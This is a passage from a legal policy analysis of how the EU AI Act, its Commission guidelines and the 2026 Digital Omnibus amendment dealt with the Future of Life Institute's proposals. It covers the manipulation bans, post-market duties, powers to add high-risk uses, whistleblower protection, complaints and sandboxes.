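The prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025. The European Commission approved a draft of its guidelines two days later and issued the formal version on 29 July. The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. The Commission wants the bans read narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

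The Commission nevertheless interprets the technique condition broadly. It counts a technique as subliminal if people remain unaware of the influence, how it works or its effects, which is much broader than Uuk's limit of 50 milliseconds. It also gives, as an example of manipulation, a company that secretly reads shoppers' emotions and offers them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy. The thirst advert is similar enough that it might now meet the technique condition, but it would still be lawful because a soft drink does no significant harm.

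The Commission does not read the word "purposefully" as bringing back the requirement of intent. The ban can still apply if an AI system learns manipulative techniques from its training data without anyone intending it. It does not apply if the manipulation is incidental and the provider has taken suitable precautions.

The Commission's guidelines give the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer people away from smoking. The Commission considers this lawful because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. So although the Commission cites autonomy as a reason for the ban, the ban protects it only where significant harm is likely. In 2023, *Strengthening the EU AI Act* had urged caution about exempting therapeutic uses because the European Medicines Agency does not regulate digital therapies. The guidelines do expect patients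 to give explicit consent to subliminal techniques in medical treatment.

The Commission comes closest to FLI's point about society in its discussion of significant harm, where it accepts that harm to individuals can combine with broader harm to society, and that the number of people affected matters. But it also insists that "the individual effects should be always material and significant". This excludes the case FLI raised in 2021, in which the harm to each individual is negligible. The Future of Privacy Forum similarly notes that political profiling could have a significant effect on citizens without causing them significant harm.

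The two million voters in the earlier example would therefore get little help from Article 5. A separate EU regulation on political advertising, adopted in 2024 and applied since October 2025, protects them better. It forbids online political advertisers to profile people using sensitive data, such as their religion or health. Advertisers may use other personal data for targeting only if they collected it from the voters themselves and have their explicit consent. The Commission was largely right that other laws could fill the gap on micro-targeting, although this one did not exist in 2021.

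Under the guidelines, long-term poverty is a relevant social or economic situation for Article 5(1)(b), and temporary unemployment or heavy debt may also count. An example of exploiting such a situation is a system that targets people in poor postcodes with adverts for predatory loans. Loneliness does not count, because anyone can experience it, but exploiting it may still violate Article 5(1)(a). Article 5(1)(b) does not mention harm to groups, but the Commission considers wider effects, including social polarisation, when judging how serious the harm is.

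Scholars had criticised the draft on similar grounds to FLI. Cohen (2023) argued that its approach was poorly designed for the threat of manipulative AI. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Missing Mechanisms of Manipulation in the EU AI Act*, wanted the law to consider harm to people's time and to their right to an unmanipulated opinion. The final Act partly addresses this criticism by listing more techniques than the draft. The guidelines also treat influence on opinions as a possible distortion of behaviour, but a changed opinion or lost time is not a significant harm by itself. The addictive advertising that worried FLI in 2021 would therefore be illegal only if it led to greater harm, such as serious depression or financial loss.

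### Enforcement and the 2026 amendment

National market surveillance authorities enforce Article 5. They can act on their own initiative or after a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a violation, so enforcement does not depend on an injured person suing. This partly addresses Smuha's concern about enforcement, although the authority must still show that significant harm has occurred or is likely. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the supervision system as highly fragmented.

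The EU amended Article 5 in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Members of the European Parliament approved the regulation by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the Parliament's *AI Act*. It added two prohibitions that apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). These cover AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual and intimate images of people without their consent, and have little to do with FLI's proposals on manipulation.

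The new bans do, however, address FLI's complaint about intended purpose, because a provider cannot avoid them by describing a harmless use. As Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains, they cover systems intended to produce such material and systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it, if the provider has not taken adequate safety measures.

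## Lifecycle duties, updating the law, and the smaller proposals

A check before sale can only cover what people know about an AI system at the time. The system may later behave differently, buyers may find new uses for it, and companies may invent products that lawmakers never considered. FLI also proposed ways to address these problems, and made several smaller proposals on rights and innovation.

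### Duties after sale

The 2021 paper probably did not make a separate request for duties lasting as long as a system is in use. Eryk does not list one among the top recommendations, and neither *FutureOfLifeInstitute2021PositionPaperAIAct* nor *Brakel2021FLIPosition* mentions one. The paper did recommend that providers assess all foreseeable misuses. This implies some work after sale, because providers learn about many misuses only once customers have the product.

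The 2021 draft already had lifecycle duties for high-risk systems. Article 9 required providers to run risk management as a "continuous iterative process" throughout a system's lifecycle. Article 61 required them to collect and analyse data on how the system performed after sale, which the draft called post-market monitoring. Article 62 gave them at most 15 days to report a serious incident to the authorities.

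A recruitment tool might treat older applicants fairly when its provider tests it, but start rejecting them after an employer uses it for a new kind of job. Under the draft, the provider would have had to gather data that could reveal the change, reassess the risk and correct the fault. The University of Aberdeen's law centre noted in its response that the draft "promises to regulate the entire lifecycle of AI".

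The final Act changed these duties only slightly. Article 9 now requires regular "review" as well as updating, and requires providers to consider whether a system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups. Article 72, which replaced Article 61, still requires providers to follow a system's performance throughout its lifetime and check that it continues to comply (Springlex, *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan*, 2024). Where relevant, providers must now also study how the system interacts with other AI systems.

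Article 72 is weaker in one respect. It exempts police forces' sensitive operational data, so the provider of a face-matching system may never learn how often the system led officers to the wrong person.

FLI therefore deserves no credit for Articles 9 and 72. Its own contribution came in March 2022, when it proposed regular risk checks for general-purpose systems, which the draft had mostly left out. The final Act includes a similar duty for models with systemic risk.

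FLI also proposed in 2022 that national authorities enter serious incidents in an EU database, as they do for industrial accidents under the Seveso directive. Its example was the Boeing 737 MAX, which US regulators certified in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed before investigators discovered that software was forcing the nose down. FLI called this software AI-based, but it was conventional control software that reacted to a faulty sensor. The example still shows that a product with a fatal flaw can pass its checks. Under Article 73 of the final Act, national authorities must immediately notify the Commission of serious incidents, which gives it the European overview FLI wanted, but outside researchers get no database to search.

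### Adding new high-risk uses

Article 7 of the draft let the Commission add uses to Annex III by delegated act if they met both of these conditions:

- **Area:** the use fell within one of the eight areas already in Annex III.
- **Risk:** the use was at least as dangerous to health, safety or fundamental rights as those already on the list.

A companion chatbot sold as a friend for lonely people might tend to agree with users who talk about harming themselves. If it did not manipulate anyone, the bans in Article 5 would not apply. The risk to health would be serious, but friendship is not one of the eight areas, so under the draft the Commission could not have added such chatbots to the list, however many people they hurt, and would have had to propose a new law.

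Many organisations objected to this limit. In a joint statement with more than a hundred other groups, Amnesty International (2021) warned that the fixed headings would undermine the Act's "lasting relevance". Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021), researchers in Cambridge, had made the point earlier in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission’s Proposal for a Regulation*, their response to the consultation, submitted six days after FLI's. According to *Clarke2021SubmissionOfFeedback*, another note from the Utrecht collection, their main criticism was that eight categories were not enough for a technology that changes so quickly.

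Seven months later, FLI and the European Consumer Organisation proposed their own change to Article 7, which would require only one of its two conditions to be met instead of both. FLI said the draft did not cover finance, the environment or healthcare. This was only partly right, because Annex III included credit scoring, and medical devices containing AI were often high-risk under the product route.

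FLI's wording would have let the Commission add the companion chatbot because of its risk alone. It would also have let the Commission add any use within a listed area, however harmless, such as a program that arranges school timetables, because education is a listed area. The Commission would have had little reason to do this, and a court might have found it disproportionate. Still, FLI could have avoided the problem by deleting the condition on areas and keeping the one on risk.

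Lawmakers kept both conditions, so the Commission still cannot add the companion chatbot to the high-risk list, although the provider of the model it runs on may have separate duties. Article 7 of the final Act also lets the Commission modify listed uses and remove those that no longer pose a significant risk.

Article 112 offers a slower route. Every year the Commission must consider whether Annex III and the list of banned practices need changes. By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, it must also report on whether to widen Annex III's eight areas or add new ones. If it concludes that companionship should be a new area, it can propose amending the Act.

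This caution is defensible. High-risk status brings heavy duties, and under EU law only the legislature may decide a law's essential elements, which arguably include adding a new sector. But the condition on risk would have given the Commission a fairly clear standard, and Parliament and the Council can each block a delegated act.

How much the limit matters depends on how quickly the EU can legislate. The Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. The 2026 amendment, which added the two new bans to Article 5, took about eight months, but lawmakers had a deadline because the high-risk rules were about to apply. Without a deadline, they could take much longer to address a new risk.

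### Who may change the law

According to *FutureOfLifeInstitute2021PositionPaperAIAct*, the 2021 paper proposed letting the European Artificial Intelligence Board change the Act "on its own and without restrictions". The note's author read this as a power to rewrite the law and considered it risky, even with a group of experts to help the Board.

The quoted words could also mean something milder, that the Board should be free to recommend changes without waiting for the Commission to ask. FLI's 2022 text supports this reading, since it asked that the Board monitor new technology, "be able to recommend changes" and give opinions on the list of high-risk areas. But FLI may instead have scaled down its request by then.

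Giving the Board the power to rewrite the Act would have been unlawful. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows a law to delegate the power to amend its non-essential elements, but only to the Commission. That power cannot be "without restrictions", because the law must define the power's aims, content, scope and duration, and Parliament or the Council may revoke it.

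EU agencies can have some powers of their own. In 2014 the Court of Justice upheld the power of the European Securities and Markets Authority to ban short selling in an emergency, partly because the law set precise conditions for its use. The EU's financial supervisory authorities also draft technical rules that the Commission then adopts. FLI could have proposed the same for AI, with the Board drafting changes to Annex III and the Commission adopting them. This would have brought in technical expertise without changing the treaties.

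If FLI only wanted a Board that could give opinions without being asked, it largely succeeded. Article 66 of the final Act allows this, including opinions on whether to amend Annex III or revise the bans. The Board has one representative from each member state. It first met on 10 September 2024, and the European Commission lists eight meetings up to June 2026. One document it has endorsed, which explains how the Act fits together with the rules on medical devices, is useful but concerns applying the law more than updating it.

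The Commission has most of the real power. Its AI Office, which was not in the 2021 draft, supervises general-purpose models. A scientific panel of independent experts advises the Office and can formally alert it to a model that may pose a systemic risk. The panel resembles the expert group that FLI proposed, but it mainly serves the AI Office, not the Board. FLI lists November 2024 feedback on the panel among its key documents.

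The Commission can also change the computing threshold for systemic risk by delegated act. By lowering it, the Commission can bring many more general-purpose models under the strictest duties. This makes the Act more adaptable here than under Article 7, which does not let the Commission add companion chatbots to Annex III.

### The smaller proposals

The table shows what became of FLI's smaller requests. The year in brackets is the year of the FLI paper that made the request, and 2022 refers to the March 2022 recommendations.

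| FLI's request | 2021 draft | Final Act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection and an outside channel (2021) | Nothing | Article 87 applies the EU's whistleblower directive | Granted |
| Right to take legal action (2021) | Nothing | Complaints under Article 85, explanations under Article 86 | Partly granted |
| Duty on authorities to investigate each complaint and report back (2022) | Nothing | Authorities must take complaints into account | Mostly refused |
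| Europe-wide sandboxes with an online portal (2021) | National sandboxes, optional | Article 57: at least one per member state, and a common online interface | Partly granted |
| Sandboxes open to small firms from outside the EU (2021) | Nothing | Priority for small firms with an office or branch in the EU | No special access |
| Professional standards for AI doing the work of doctors, lawyers or financial advisers (2021) | Nothing | Nothing | Refused |
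| Disclosure of an AI system's conflicts of interest (2022) | Nothing | Nothing | Refused |
| Regulators with sufficient capacity (2022) | Adequate money and expert staff | Much the same | Already in the draft |

#### Whistleblowers

FLI argued that developers may be the only people able to tell how dangerous a system is. In 2022 it linked to an article about Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She says Google fired her, while Google said she had resigned.

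Article 87 would probably not have helped Gebru. It relies on a directive that protects people who report breaches of the law, and her paper criticised a technology without accusing Google of breaking the law. FLI's own text relied on the same directive, so it would have had the same gap. The protection is valuable, however, to an engineer who discovers that a company has falsified its safety documents. Since November 2025 the AI Office has also had a secure channel for such reports.

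#### Complaints and redress

Like FLI, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, asked for redress. It wanted people affected by AI to have rights of complaint and collective action, according to EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence* (2022).

Article 85 of the final Act lets anyone who has grounds to suspect a violation complain, including a trade union on behalf of its members. The right FLI proposed was narrower, covering citizens who believed that an AI system had infringed their own rights, but it would have required the authority to investigate and tell the complainant the outcome. Article 85 only requires the authority to take the complaint into account.

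Article 86 lets people ask a deployer to explain the role a high-risk system played in a decision that seriously affected them. It covers nearly all of Annex III, including decisions on jobs and credit. If a bank uses an AI system to refuse someone a loan, that person can demand an explanation and complain to the authority, but the Act does not entitle them to compensation.

People harmed by an AI system must seek compensation under other laws. The Act allows consumer organisations to bring collective actions over violations. The EU has also extended its product liability rules to software, and member states must apply the revised rules from 9 December 2026. These rules cover injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not an unfair refusal of credit. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and later withdrew it. FLI's request for a right to take legal action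 has therefore been only partly met.

#### Sandboxes

Under the final Act, companies that test a system in a sandbox and follow the plan agreed with the regulator in good faith do not face fines for violations, though they remain liable for any damage they cause.

The Future of Life Institute worried that companies would face a "bewildering range" of national schemes, so in its 2022 paper it proposed a single EU sandbox, with legal support and other services for small firms. Lawmakers at first chose national sandboxes with a common online interface. The 2026 amendment allowed the AI Office to run an EU-level sandbox, with priority for smaller companies. That sandbox is open only to systems that the Office supervises, such as those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. A start-up that builds a recruitment tool on another company's model would normally still need a national sandbox.

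FLI also hoped that admitting small foreign firms to sandboxes would spread EU standards abroad. *Brakel2021FLIPosition* doubts that many would come if they could test their systems elsewhere. This seems right for firms that do not plan to sell in Europe, but those that do will have to meet EU standards anyway, and they could learn how in a sandbox.

#### Professional duties and conflicts of interest

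FLI's request to apply professional standards to AI systems was one of its more original ideas. A financial adviser must put the client's interests first, and a lawyer must keep the client's secrets. The final Act requires a high-risk system to be accurate and secure, but does not require it to be loyal to the person it advises.

The idea is hard to turn into law because professional rules differ between member states and are designed for people who can lose a licence, which a chatbot cannot. Lawmakers could instead have placed specific duties on the provider, such as confidentiality and advice in the user's interest, but FLI did not spell this out.

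Its 2022 request that providers disclose any possible conflict of interest was more practical. This would have applied, for instance, when a chatbot recommends an investment fund whose manager pays the chatbot's owner. EU consumer law already prohibits hidden advertising, and financial law restricts some of these payments, but in both cases someone has to show that an existing rule applies to the chatbot. A disclosure duty in the Act would have been simple and cheap, and leaving it out was a missed opportunity.

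### The Digital Omnibus

The July 2026 amendment is better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

The amendment mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the text reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), this was because the technical standards and the national authorities were late. The rules for uses in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. More than five years after the 2021 paper, no provider yet has to carry out the risk management in Article 9. Article 72 is in a different chapter, but it can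 have little effect before the rules that define high-risk systems apply.

The Omnibus also relaxed the monitoring rules. The original Article 72, as shown on Springlex, required the Commission to issue a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. The amended version in the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter IX* calls only for guidance and a template by 2 September 2027, and the recitals describe the template as voluntary. Providers can more easily adapt their plans to their own products, but authorities will find the plans harder to compare.

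By August 2027, the Commission must adopt delegated acts specifying where product law already gives equal protection for AI in products such as medical devices. Under the text on EUR-Lex, it can limit many of the Act's duties in those cases, including those in Article 9, provided that overall protection does not fall. This avoids duplicate paperwork if the two sets of rules are equivalent. The Omnibus gave the Commission this new power to limit duties but did not change Article 7, so the Commission gained no new power to add high-risk areas.

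CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) emphasises the stronger role of the AI Office. With some exceptions, the Office now has sole responsibility for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI in very large online platforms and search engines. If a national authority asks the Office to act against one of these systems, it must say within four months whether it will.

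The postponement has a lasting effect because older systems get a grace period. If a company lawfully sells its first copy of a recruitment tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the high-risk requirements until it changes the design significantly. A provider that discovers a bias might put off a thorough redesign because the improved version would have to comply in full. The grace period spares companies from rebuilding products that were legal when they launched, but some high-risk systems could remain in use for years without the lifecycle duties that the Commission proposed in 2021.
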